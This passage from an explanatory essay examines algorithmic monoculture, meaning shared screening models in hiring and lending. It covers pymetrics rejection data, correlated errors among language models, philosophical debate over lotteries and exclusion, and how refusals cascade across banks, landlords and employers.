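Few people apply for hundreds of jobs, so the researchers also ran a more realistic version. They limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the models that person had faced. This left an average of 145 models per person, from which they drew random sets of different sizes. The share of people with no recommendation fell below 0.1 percent only at 25 applications, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent.

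Since 0.1 percent of 939 people is less than one person, the figure of 25 depends heavily on the few applicants with the worst prospects. If the least successful applicant chose models at random from all 495, they would have about a one-in-three chance of getting no recommendation after ten applications, and about a 6 percent chance after 25. Every applicant in the sample was recommended by at least one of this vendor's models, but applicants had no way of knowing which models would recommend them.

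### How much of the excess comes from the vendor?

For comparison, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. No single vendor screened all the applications. To follow one "applicant" across companies, the researchers grouped résumés that had the same name, race, sex, age group and a few other details. The table shows the share of applicants who had no success anywhere. The expected figures for pymetrics come from the simple calculation above, and those for the fictitious résumés from the study's baseline.

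| Data | Applications each | Applicants | Expected by chance | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | 4 | 35,712 | 3% | 10% |
| pymetrics | 10 | 522 | 0.02% | 4% |
| Fictitious résumés | 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| Fictitious résumés | 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| Fictitious résumés | 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |

The results for the fictitious résumés are close to what we would expect if employers made their decisions independently. The researchers therefore suggest that the excess at pymetrics may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic screening.

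The comparison can't support so strong a conclusion. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing, so there was little reason for rejections to cluster on particular ones. Real applicants differ in lasting ways, such as having skills that most employers want or doing badly on most tests, so their rejections would cluster even if no two employers shared any software.

Differences between applicants could in principle produce the rejection rates seen at pymetrics with no contribution from the vendor. Suppose 15 percent of applicants fail 88 percent of the screens they face, the other 85 percent fail 34 percent, and each employer decides separately with unrelated software. The average rejection rate would be 42 percent. About 10 percent of people who apply to four positions would fail at all of them, as would about 4 percent of those who apply to ten. All three figures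 match the pymetrics data, and they require a correlation of only about 0.15 between any two employers' decisions.

Toups and colleagues fitted a similar model to the commercial systems they studied. It matched the data if about a quarter of cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as the average, an assumption they considered quite extreme. They also compared two medical models with two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions. Both pairs erred on the same images more often than they would have if their errors were independent, and the dermatologists did so more than the models. On images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models' shared errors were almost exactly as frequent as independence would produce. People who share no software can therefore misjudge the same cases, often because the cases are hard.

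Hard cases don't explain all the joint failures, however. The two models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than the baseline on the darkest skin, but 1.5 points less often on the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Commercial systems that read facial expressions also failed together on some faces that nearly all human annotators labelled the same way.

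Applicants' behaviour may also inflate the pymetrics figures. People usually stop applying once they find a job, so those who reach ten applications will include many whose earlier applications failed. This could raise the observed rate above the baseline even if everyone were equally qualified and all decisions were independent. The simulation avoids this problem because it scores a random sample of applicants with models for jobs they never applied for, but it doesn't remove the lasting differences between applicants.

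The vendor probably contributed to the excess. Forty-two of its models served more than one employer, so an applicant who met the same model twice within 330 days would get the same score both times, though this was rare. Reusing game results probably mattered more often. Someone who plays badly because of a noisy room or an old phone carries that result to every pymetrics client for 330 days, whereas separate vendors would each give a new test. Rejections of this kind don't reflect differences in ability. Researchers could estimate their number by checking, among people who played the games twice, whether decisions based on the same session agree more than decisions based on different sessions. A better test would put the same applicants through two vendors' screens and compare agreement within each vendor with agreement between them. Until someone does this, the vendor's share of the excess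 is unknown.

The study also has no measure of how well the applicants would have done the jobs, so we can't tell how many of the 21 people should have been recommended. If recruiters sometimes overrule the software, fewer people are rejected everywhere. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues cite research on smaller applicant pools in which people shortlisted between 18 and 31 percent of candidates ranked in the bottom half. If each recruiter independently shortlisted 20 percent of those not recommended, about 11 percent of the people with ten negative recommendations would still be rejected everywhere (0.8^10), or about two of the 21. But a recommendation doesn't guarantee an interview, so some people who received one were probably still rejected everywhere.

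### Pooled figures that hide a problem

Systemic rejection becomes visible only when someone combines the records of many employers. But the same study found that combining the records hid racial disparities.

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when Bommasani, Bana and colleagues calculated the ratio for each position, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 (10.62 percent) of the 772 positions with enough data on them. Those 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87 percent of all applications from that group. For Asian applicants, 5.32 percent of positions showed adverse impact, and these received 14.74 percent of the group's applications.

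In the 82 positions, pymetrics recommended Black applicants an average of about 29 percentage points less often than the most selected group. Equal rates would have meant 11,513 more recommendations. These figures somewhat overstate the underlying gap, because the group with the highest rate at any one position is there partly by chance. The gaps are still large, but pooling all positions hid them because most Black applicants' applications went to other positions. Grouping the positions by occupation also hid almost all of them. Only architecture and engineering jobs had a ratio below 0.8, for both Black and Asian applicants.

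Luck is unlikely to explain most of the 82 positions, because the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. Without that correction, the count would be 136. The difference between 10.62 percent of positions and 25.87 percent of applications arises partly because a gap is easier to confirm at a position with many applicants, so the test flags large positions more often. The 82 positions averaged nearly 490 applications each from Black applicants. The figures therefore don't show that anything steered Black applicants towards the worst models.

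Adding sex to the analysis changed little. Adverse impact appeared for Black women at 8.48 percent of the positions with enough data, and for Black men at 9.67 percent.

Each of the 82 positions failed its own test, so this is a fault in the components, not a harm of composition. It is surprising because pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Company-funded external researchers confirmed that the seven models they inspected were trained under a constraint against adverse impact. A model can meet that constraint on its training data and still show a gap if later applicants differ from the people in that data, though the study doesn't test this explanation.

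About 60 percent of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers chose whether pymetrics could ask, and 974 positions had too little data on Black applicants to analyse. The researchers therefore expect that adverse impact affected more people than they could count. The percentage of positions with adverse impact is harder to predict, since employers that let pymetrics ask about race may differ from those that don't. The choice of method matters in practice because New York City's guidance on bias audits appears to let auditors merge data from several employers.

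### Do different language models make different mistakes?

Employers can now have a language model read résumés directly, and each employer can choose its own. This would protect applicants if the models made unrelated mistakes, but in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues tested over 350 models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

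The researchers then had 20 models rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and simulated firms that all advertise the same job and interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. If all the firms used the same model, they would pick the same people and exclude 75 percent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got no interview, though some of them may just be a poor fit for the job.

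A high correlation can also exaggerate how alike the models are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasts on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research rather than from people answering the same questions, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

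Choosing models from different developers seems to help less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two models both accept the same false claim. They found an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family of models and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Their formula is the one given earlier for two lenders, with false claims in place of creditworthy applicants. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, both accept the same claim 9.8 percent of the time at the higher correlation and 8.2 percent at the lower. The measured rates of joint error were 9.8 and 8.9 percent. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, joint error was slightly more common in mixed-family pairs, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4. Joint error ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent across pairs,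 so the accuracy of the individual models can easily matter more than who made them.

Results for pairs of models can also mislead about larger groups. A job seeker who sends ten applications needs to know how often all ten are rejected. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Shared mistakes therefore hurt a majority vote much more than they hurt someone who needs only one correct decision.

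That figure may be too reassuring, because some models pick the right option by luck. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) compared 67 models and found almost no multiple-choice questions that all of them got wrong. On open-ended problems, where lucky guesses are much less likely, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs of models implied. The same science questions gave either result, depending on whether the models were given options. A yes-or-no hiring decision is closer to multiple choice, so an unqualified or misjudged applicant may eventually get a lucky yes. However, the models in these tests were not making hiring decisions.

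#### When retraining helps

Whether a vendor can make its models fail on different people depends on why the models fail. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two causes. Training usually involves randomness, such as in a model's starting values. If an applicant's rejection depends on this randomness, the vendor can train several equally accurate models on the same data, and the applicant will probably pass at least one. But if the data contain nobody like the applicant, all the models may fail on that applicant, and training more won't help.

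Suppose one qualified applicant in 1,000 has an unusual career path. A random sample of 1,000 past applicants has a 37 percent chance of including no such person. The chance falls to 5 percent with 3,000 applicants and to 0.7 percent with 5,000. Cohen and colleagues prove that in the worst case nothing can substitute for the extra data.

Nobody in the pymetrics simulation failed with every model, which may be partly because each client supplied its own employees as training data. If 2 percent of good employees play the games in an unusual way, there is a 36 percent chance that a training set of 50 employees includes none of them. These gaps would differ between clients.

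### Does the concentration last?

If every buyer in a market prefers the same supplier, that supplier runs out of capacity or raises its price, which may weaken the preference. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated this with 50 AI agents that each hired one of 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each agent ranked three companies, and its load went to the first one that had room. Companies that turned loads away raised their prices, and customers' ratings accumulated.

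On the first day, an average of 79 percent of the agents' first choices went to three companies. Agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had the same favourite when they faced the same set of companies. But the top three companies' share fell during the first week and settled at about 42 percent, compared with 18 percent if agents chose at random. In one run, the first day's favourite reached the maximum price within 13 days, and its share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 percent. Agents whose first choices were full or expensive tried companies with no ratings, which could then earn some.

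The limit on capacity caused most of the favourite's loss of share. When the researchers made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite lost share more slowly but ended up with about the same amount. This correction raised average prices from 0.53 to 0.96 in the simulation's units and halved the buyers' gains from trade.

Showing agents how much capacity each company had left worked better than waiting for prices to rise. It cut the final concentration by about a third and doubled the buyers' gains, because agents avoided full companies from the start. Mixing agents from the three developers had no clear effect, although five runs were too few to rule out a modest one. The choice of developer still mattered in some conditions. When agents could see all 20 companies, markets with only Claude agents ended up much less concentrated than the others.

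Ezaki and colleagues gave every agent the same prompt except for its stated priority, such as low cost or reliability. They therefore regard the first day's concentration as an upper limit on what independently designed agents would produce. The market is also simplified, since the trucking companies don't act strategically and agents face no penalty for choosing an unreliable one.

Hiring software has weaker limits on rejecting the same people repeatedly. It can recommend the same applicant to any number of employers, and nothing in it prompts a review of the people it rejected. Only when a popular applicant accepts one job do the other employers have to look further down their lists. A shared algorithm may therefore change who is left without a job more than how many people are. The pymetrics data can't test this because they end at the recommendation.

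## Does one shared algorithm shut out more people, or only different ones?

When there are fewer jobs than applicants, some applicants won't get one, whatever software the employers use. Critics of shared algorithms therefore have to explain why it is worse for the same person to be rejected every time, or show that these algorithms shut out more people. Their opponents think the critics have done neither, at least for hiring.

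### The complaint of someone rejected everywhere

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) begin by conceding that an employer who uses an arbitrary rule, meaning one that serves the employer's aims poorly, doesn't thereby wrong the people it turns away. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is choosing badly, but an applicant who objected would have to claim that employers owe it to applicants to run their businesses efficiently, which is an odd thing to be owed. Racial discrimination is still wrong, for other reasons, and an employer that promised to use certain criteria should use them.

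But if most employers adopt the same rule, people without purple shoelaces have almost nowhere to work. Creel and Hellman argue that losing access to a whole area of life, such as employment or credit, needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even an accurate rule may not be sufficiently justified, since the main argument for it is that it helps the company. They don't defend the underlying premise at length, which they say would take an article or book of its own, but they point to several theories of justice that would support it.

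Arbitrary rules can come from accidents in the training data. Creel and Hellman describe software that seemed to detect pneumonia in lung scans but had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which the ambulance's scanner stamped on its images. A hiring model might similarly mark down everyone from one college because the few graduates of that college in its training data did badly. An audit that compares results by race and sex could miss such a rule.

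At MIT's *AI4Society Seminar* (2025), Creel asked whether this kind of exclusion is unfair only when it is correlated with bias. In an unpublished manuscript, which Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan describe in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, she argues that the harm can't be reduced to discrimination. She relies on contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an arrangement is wrong if someone could reasonably reject the principles that allow it. A person whom every employer rejects has a strong complaint, but whether it is reasonable to reject the arrangement depends on how much the alternatives would burden everyone else. If employers could spread rejections around at little expense, nobody would have as strong a complaint against that as the excluded person has now. But the alternative must reduce systemic rejection, because if it only moved the burden to other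 people, they could make the same complaint. Creel would prefer each firm to add some randomness to its decisions.

### What a lottery would cost

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) work out what this might involve in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. Suppose two patients need the same kidney, and their chances of surviving with it are 51 and 49 percent. Always choosing the first gives the second no chance of getting it, although their claims are almost equal. The philosopher John Broome proposed a lottery weighted by the strength of each claim. Brad Hooker, also a philosopher, objected that the weaker claimant would sometimes win even when the claims were very unequal, such as when the survival chances were 99 and 1 percent.

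Jain and colleagues therefore suggest a partial lottery. If 1,000 people apply for 250 places, the top 125 get places outright, and the next 250 enter a weighted draw for the other 125. In one set of simulations, this lowered the expected value of the selections by about 2 percent and reduced systemic rejection by more than 20 percent when there were more than two decision makers. They also tested it on the records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland, where the aim was to identify those who would stay out of work for at least a year. Ordinary ranking was right about 63 percent of the time, and the partial lottery lowered this by 0.8 percentage points.

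Partial lotteries help people near the cutoff. If five programmes with 250 places each use the same ranking, the person in 300th place never gets in. With five separate partial lotteries, that person has roughly an even chance each time and would miss out on all five about 3 percent of the time. The person in 400th place still has no chance anywhere, so partial lotteries do nothing for someone the algorithm badly misjudges, which was the case that most worried Creel and Hellman.

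Jain and colleagues tested a variation that may reach some of those people. They retrained a model 11 times on different samples of the data and gave a chance to anyone whom at least one version ranked high enough. For one type of model, this lowered accuracy by 0.2 points, compared with 0.6 for randomising the same number of places near the cutoff. They don't recommend lotteries everywhere. A criminal court, for example, has to judge each defendant separately and isn't sharing out a limited number of acquittals.

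### The jobs still go to somebody

Raghavan helped introduce the idea of algorithmic monoculture in 2021, but he and Hedden now think critics of monoculture have overstated the danger of exclusion. They consider firms that hire entirely by algorithm, one after another, each taking the highest-ranked person still available. If the firms share a ranking, the runner-up at the first firm gets the job at the second, so rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by all. Peng and Garg (2023) had already made a more general point in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*: if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one.

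Hedden and Raghavan give an example with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that each hire one person. If the firms share an algorithm, it can rank the candidates in six ways. C is jobless only in the two rankings that put C last (A-B-C and B-A-C).

With two algorithms there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. C is jobless in 12 of them:

| Top of Firm 1's ranking | Firm 2's ranking | Pairs that leave C jobless |
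|---|---|---|
| A (2 rankings) | B above C (3 rankings) | 6 |
| B (2 rankings) | A above C (3 rankings) | 6 |
| C (2 rankings) | any (6 rankings) | 0 |

C has a one in three chance of getting no job whether the firms share one algorithm or use two different ones. With two algorithms, both rank C last in only 4 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, but C can also lose without coming last. If Firm 1 ranks the candidates A-C-B and Firm 2 ranks them B-C-A, Firm 1 hires A and Firm 2 hires B, so C gets no job despite being second on both lists.

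The example treats every ranking as equally likely. With two jobs for three people, any arrangement that treats the candidates alike leaves each jobless a third of the time. So the conclusion comes from the fixed number of jobs, and the argument depends on that assumption.

### Groups, chances and repeated rejection

Even if the number of jobless people stays the same, a shared algorithm might be more likely to exclude a whole social group. Hedden and Raghavan say this depends on what we know about the algorithms. If rankings are random, the risk is the same whether employers share one algorithm or use a mixture. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, sharing one guarantees that a group is excluded. If no algorithm does this, sharing one guarantees that no group is entirely excluded, while a mixture could still exclude one by chance. They don't think any of these cases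 is obviously the most realistic.

This is correct, but it counts only the complete exclusion of a group. Suppose 50 men and 50 women compete for five jobs at each of ten firms, and every algorithm gives three of the five jobs to one sex and two to the other. If the firms share an algorithm, neither sex is excluded completely, but one gets 30 jobs and the other gets 20, an impact ratio of 0.67. If five algorithms favour men and five favour women, each sex gets 25 jobs. Using different algorithms would not help if all ten favoured the same sex, which could easily happen if developers trained them on similar records. Hedden and Raghavan also note that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct.

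Another version of the objection is that a fixed shared ranking gives the people at the bottom no chance of a job, while several algorithms might give almost everyone some chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness, and that even with several algorithms everyone's chance is 0 or 1 if the rankings and the order of hiring are fixed. They also question Broome's view that people with weaker claims should still have some chance, since he offers no real argument for it. Even if he is right, using several algorithms could make things worse. If two candidates' merits warrant chances of 0.9 and 0.1, giving the job to the stronger one for certain comes closer to those chances than tossing a coin would.

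That is a good argument against relying on variety alone, but Creel prefers randomisation. A weighted lottery could give the two candidates chances of exactly 0.9 and 0.1. The remaining disagreement is about whether having had a chance is worth anything to someone who loses, and data on hiring are unlikely to settle it.

Finally, a shared algorithm might leave the same people jobless year after year. Hedden and Raghavan show that several different algorithms can do this too. Suppose two firms each hire one person. Firm 1 ranks the candidates A-B-C and Firm 2 ranks them C-B-A, so A and C get jobs. Next year both rankings reverse, and B is jobless again. If the firms had shared a ranking, reversing it would have given a job to the person who had come last. Hedden and Raghavan add that any decent algorithm takes account of new credentials and recent performance at work.

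But someone who had no job last year has no recent performance to show. Jain and colleagues call this "patterned inequality", in which one success strengthens a person's next application and people who lose early fall further behind. An algorithm that rewards experience may keep choosing the same people because it responds to new information. This can happen with one algorithm or with many, so it is a stronger argument for lotteries than for using a variety of algorithms.

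### Loans, interviews and empty posts

Hedden and Raghavan extend their argument to credit, on the grounds that lenders have a limited amount to lend and borrowers can take on only so much debt. Suppose two lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of 1,000 creditworthy applicants. If there is money for only 900 loans, 100 people go without a loan whichever applicants the lenders choose. But if each lender approves everyone above a fixed cutoff, 900 people can borrow when the lenders share a model and 990 when their errors are independent.

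Hedden and Raghavan accept that fixed cutoffs change the result, but they say that using them in hiring amounts to assuming there are more jobs when firms use different algorithms. Fixed cutoffs are a fairly natural assumption for loans. A bank that expects to lose money on anyone below its cutoff has little reason to lower the cutoff when it has funds left, since it can invest them elsewhere. When lenders' mistakes coincide more often in one group than in another, the resulting gaps between groups also depend on lenders approving everyone who passes.

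One person can also interview with ten employers. Suppose each employer interviews 100 of the same 1,000 applicants. If they share a ranking, they all interview the same 100 people, and the other 900 get no interviews. If their rankings are unrelated, about 650 people get at least one interview.

Creel says that an applicant has a chance at a job only if a human will consider the application. Hedden and Raghavan think this is a mistake, and compare it to saying that a sports team that misses the playoffs never had a chance of winning the championship. They agree that an interview can give someone practice or confidence, but think it usually has little value unless it changes who gets the job. They therefore study fully automated hiring, reasoning that if this extreme form of monoculture is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too. That step is doubtful, because in their model one firm's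 choice removes a candidate from the next firm's list, which protects the runner-up, whereas passing one firm's résumé screen doesn't remove a candidate from another firm's list.

Shared screening might also reduce the number of people who get jobs. If each of the ten employers has 20 posts, the 100 people they all interviewed can fill at most 100 of the 200 posts. If the employers go back to their lists to fill the rest, the total number of people hired stays the same. If some instead give up or leave posts empty for months, more people are out of work. Hedden and Raghavan mention this congestion as a small caveat, but see no reason, absent evidence, to expect a substantial difference in unemployment.

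The evidence so far doesn't show whether a shared algorithm shuts out more people or only different ones. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues published their pymetrics results in May 2026, a month after Hedden and Raghavan's paper, but those results cover only the algorithm's recommendations, not who was hired. To test the question, researchers would need to track vacancies as well as applicants, and compare how many posts stay empty when employers in the same market share a vendor and when they don't.

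### When better rankings produce worse hires

A shared algorithm can also lead firms to hire worse candidates, even if it is more accurate than the firms' own judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this for two firms that hire one person each, one after the other in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. In a firm's own ranking, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes that ranking half as likely, so the best candidate comes first 57 percent of the time. The algorithm is slightly better. Each wrong pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.46, and the best candidate comes first 60 percent of the time. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

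| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 6.21 | 6.14 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.38 | 6.18 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But if both use it, their hires are worth 6.18 on average, less than the 6.21 they would get if neither did. The better ranking raises the average value of the first firm's hire from 7.14 to 7.36. The firm that hires second must take the next name on the same list, worth 5.00 on average, instead of the 5.27 it would get with a fresh ranking of its own.

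Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two fairly mild conditions, some algorithm has this effect no matter how accurate the firms' own rankings are. But the loss may be small. In the example it is about half a percent, and both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm if it put the best candidate first 61 percent of the time.

Peng and Garg find a larger effect with many firms. In their model, each algorithm's score is a candidate's true quality plus a random error, and firms make offers to everyone above a common cutoff. With independent algorithms, a candidate needs only one high score to get an offer. As the number of scores grows, the better of two candidates becomes more likely to have the higher top score, so in a very large market almost all the jobs go to the best candidates. With a single shared algorithm, the errors remain however many firms use it. This result holds only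 if very large errors are rare. If they are common, the highest scores depend on luck, and in the limit, hiring with many algorithms is no better than hiring at random.

In Peng and Garg's model, sharing an algorithm also has some advantages. An applicant who gets one offer gets them all and can choose their favourite employer. Sharing also reduces the advantage people get from being able to send more applications.

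Hedden and Raghavan take the accuracy argument more seriously than the one about exclusion, but they doubt that real errors are independent. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive applicants, for instance, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Firms can also look for their own information when they would benefit from it. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, if firms choose their methods freely, the total value of their hires is at least half the best possible. This allows a loss of up to half, although they say the loss is usually much smaller.

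Perhaps the most compelling objection, in their view, is that a platform may never discover it has underrated someone if recruiters never see that person as a result. Separate algorithms start with different mistakes, so the firms using them try more people overall. In simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, firms with separate information made better hires than firms that shared one equally good source.

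### Fixing a monoculture

Firms could recover the lost accuracy by combining all their algorithms into one, called an ensemble. When Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from a pool of 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that ranked candidates by the average of every firm's estimates produced the best hires. Separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm was further behind. Somebody has to collect all those estimates, though. If one firm uses a personality test and another reads applicants' social media, the ensemble needs both for every applicant. Hedden and Raghavan aren't sure that this is feasible. An ensemble also does little to address Creel's complaint, because every firm still uses the same list, so the people at the bottom of it are at the bottom everywhere.

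Keeping several algorithms is also expensive. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) that few decision makers can afford to build their own, which is one reason monocultures form. A vendor could instead train many equally accurate models and give different ones to different clients. Creel and Hellman suggest going further and picking a model at random for each decision. Then, if one model overlooks Alice and another overlooks Juan, both will still get some interviews, with little or no loss of accuracy.

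Using several models instead of one shuts out fewer people only if the models differ enough. In *Allocation Multiplicity*, Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on realistic hospital data by training hundreds of nearly equally accurate models to choose patients for a care programme. In one set of simulations, there were 250 places for 1,000 patients, of whom about 320 qualified. Any single model missed roughly 32 percent of the qualified patients. Between 10 and 30 percent were not chosen by any model, depending on how the researchers varied the models. Training on different data or different facts about the patients reduced this share most, while shuffling the order of the data, which is much cheaper, reduced it little.

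They also tried a partial lottery with a single model. It lowered accuracy by about 1 percent, and in three of the four main comparisons its results varied more between runs than the results of any set of models varied between models. The improvement was modest, since two runs of the lottery still gave a patient the same result 89 to 94 percent of the time. Two selections drawn at random from all the equally accurate ones would agree only about 75 percent of the time, but drawing from that set would require already knowing who qualified.

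A lottery is the easiest of these remedies to adopt because an employer can run one without new data or its rivals' cooperation. But the employer bears the downside while applicants get most of the benefit, so few employers may run one unless a regulator or vendor makes it standard.

A vendor can also train several models so that they rarely all fail on the same person. The simplest method that Cohen and colleagues consider is to split the data and train each model on a separate part. If a model trained on one part has a 20 percent chance of misjudging a particular applicant, five models trained on five separate parts all misjudge that applicant about once in 3,000 times (0.2^5). However, each model learns from less data and may be less accurate by itself. For two models, Cohen and colleagues show that splitting can still give a better guarantee against joint mistakes than training one model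 on all the data and using it twice. The guarantee assumes that some rule the vendor's models could learn would classify everyone correctly, which is unlikely in hiring.

The method is most useful when an applicant needs only one acceptance and the number of acceptances isn't limited, as with loans from lenders that use fixed cutoffs. When the number of places is fixed, an applicant who gets a place because of the method takes one that would have gone to someone else.

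Splitting the data also can't remove a fault in a base model that all the lenders build on. Suppose half of the available base models give a lender a 90 percent chance of misjudging a certain borrower, and the other half give a 10 percent chance. If five lenders each pick a base model independently, all five misjudge the borrower about 3 percent of the time (0.5^5). If they share one, the figure rises to about 30 percent, because half the time the shared model is one with the 90 percent chance.

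## Can decisions in separate services compound into a wrong that none of them commits?

A bank, a landlord and an employer can use different software and still turn away the same person, because one refusal can make the next more likely. Each may judge correctly on the information it has, but the applicant can end up without a loan, a home or a job, even though no single organisation decided all three.

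### How one refusal leads to another

Bias can spread when one organisation's output becomes another's input. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) call this "cascading algorithmic bias" in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, a study of 15 US legal actions. Their main example is the credit score. US banks once refused mortgages in many Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining, and its effects can still lower people's scores. When landlords, insurers and employers use those scores, the disadvantage spreads to housing, insurance and work. Chien and colleagues found that investigators lack methods for measuring how much the disadvantage grows as it spreads.

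Organisations can also copy the same record. Suppose three agencies keep separate address lists, and each has the wrong address for 1 percent of people. If the errors are independent, all three are wrong for one person in a million. If the agencies copy one central register with the same error rate, all three are wrong for one person in a hundred. The register reduces the share of people with any error from about 3 percent to 1 percent, but the people in that 1 percent can't find an agency that has the right address and may struggle to get the error corrected. According to the blog Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a Dutch government advisory council reported in 2011 that the state assumed its shared data were reliable and shifted problems with the data onto citizens.

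Accurate records can also link services, because a loss in one area can lower a person's standing in another. Someone who loses a job may miss rent payments, and correcting the data would not help them with the next landlord, because the record of missed payments is true.

Suppose a bank, a landlord and an employer each refuse 10 percent of applicants, and 1,000 people apply to all three in that order. If the decisions are independent, one person receives three refusals (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Now suppose the chance of refusal rises to 30 percent after one earlier refusal and to 50 percent after two. Then 15 people receive three refusals (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.5).

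| Refusals | People, independent decisions | People, linked decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 787 |
| One | 243 | 141 |
| Two | 27 | 57 |
| Three | 1 | 15 |

People receive an average of 0.3 refusals in both columns, and an auditor at any one service would find the same 10 percent refusal rate. The links concentrate refusals on fewer people, as a shared model does. The links also help people with clean records. To keep its overall rate at 10 percent, the landlord refuses only 7.8 percent of the people the bank accepted, and the employer refuses only 5.2 percent of those both accepted.

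An excess like this doesn't prove that one refusal causes the next. As with the pymetrics applicants, lasting differences between people, here perhaps in income, could produce the same pattern even if no decision affected any other. Hiding earlier refusals from the employer would help only if the employer was reacting to them. Researchers could test whether one refusal leads to another by comparing people just below the bank's cutoff with people just above it. Those applicants are nearly alike, so if landlords later treat the two groups very differently, the bank's decision is probably the reason.

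### When a decision changes the next round

Links can also run through time, when an organisation's decisions change the people or the data it will judge next. In an early study of this, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked whether lending to two groups at equal rates helps the disadvantaged one. In their experiments, a borrower who repays gains 75 points of credit score, and one who defaults loses 150. If p is the chance of repaying, the expected change in score is:

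75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

So a loan raises a borrower's expected score only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds. The bank is usually more cautious. If a default costs it four times as much as a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at 80 percent. Suppose a disadvantaged group has 300 members:

| Members | Chance of repaying | Expected change in score from a loan |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 85% | +41 |
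| 100 | 60% | −15 |
| 100 | 40% | −60 |

A bank that wants only profit lends to the 100 people with an 85 percent chance of repaying, which raises the group's average score by about 14 points. If the bank has to satisfy demographic parity, a test meant to protect this group, it must match its lending rate in a richer group. It then approves all 300 people, and the group's average score falls by about 11 points.

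Liu and colleagues applied their model to US credit scores from 2003. Requiring equal lending rates across groups lowered the Black group's average score when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a good loan. When a default cost ten times that profit, the bank lent so cautiously that the requirement did not lower the average. Equal opportunity, which requires equal lending rates only among people who would repay, did not lower the average in either case.

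These results depend on the assumed gains and losses in score, and the model covers only one round of lending. In the model, a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged, so the results don't directly count the harm of going without a loan. Liu and colleagues add that fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates a group's ability to repay.

Later research looks at longer periods and other remedies. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending system that satisfies demographic parity at launch but becomes unfair as defaults lower one group's scores. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) identifies conditions in which any change to the cutoffs either preserves the inequality or hurts the better-off group without helping the worse-off one.

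In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) reach the more hopeful conclusion that a fairer lending policy may also save the lender money. They judge each policy by the population it produces. If a loan pays for training that leads to a raise, the borrower returns as a better risk. For policies that never lower any group's acceptance rate, the lender saves money when disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point end up costing it less if they are approved than if they are refused.

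In credit-score data, Valdrighi and colleagues found that giving fairness only a small weight was a poor choice for a lender that counts gains and losses only on the loans it makes, because some fairer policy was at least as good for the lender. But if the lender also counts wrongful refusals as errors, its results can improve because borrowers have become less able to repay, since refusing them is then correct and costs the lender nothing.

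#### Patrols that produce their own evidence

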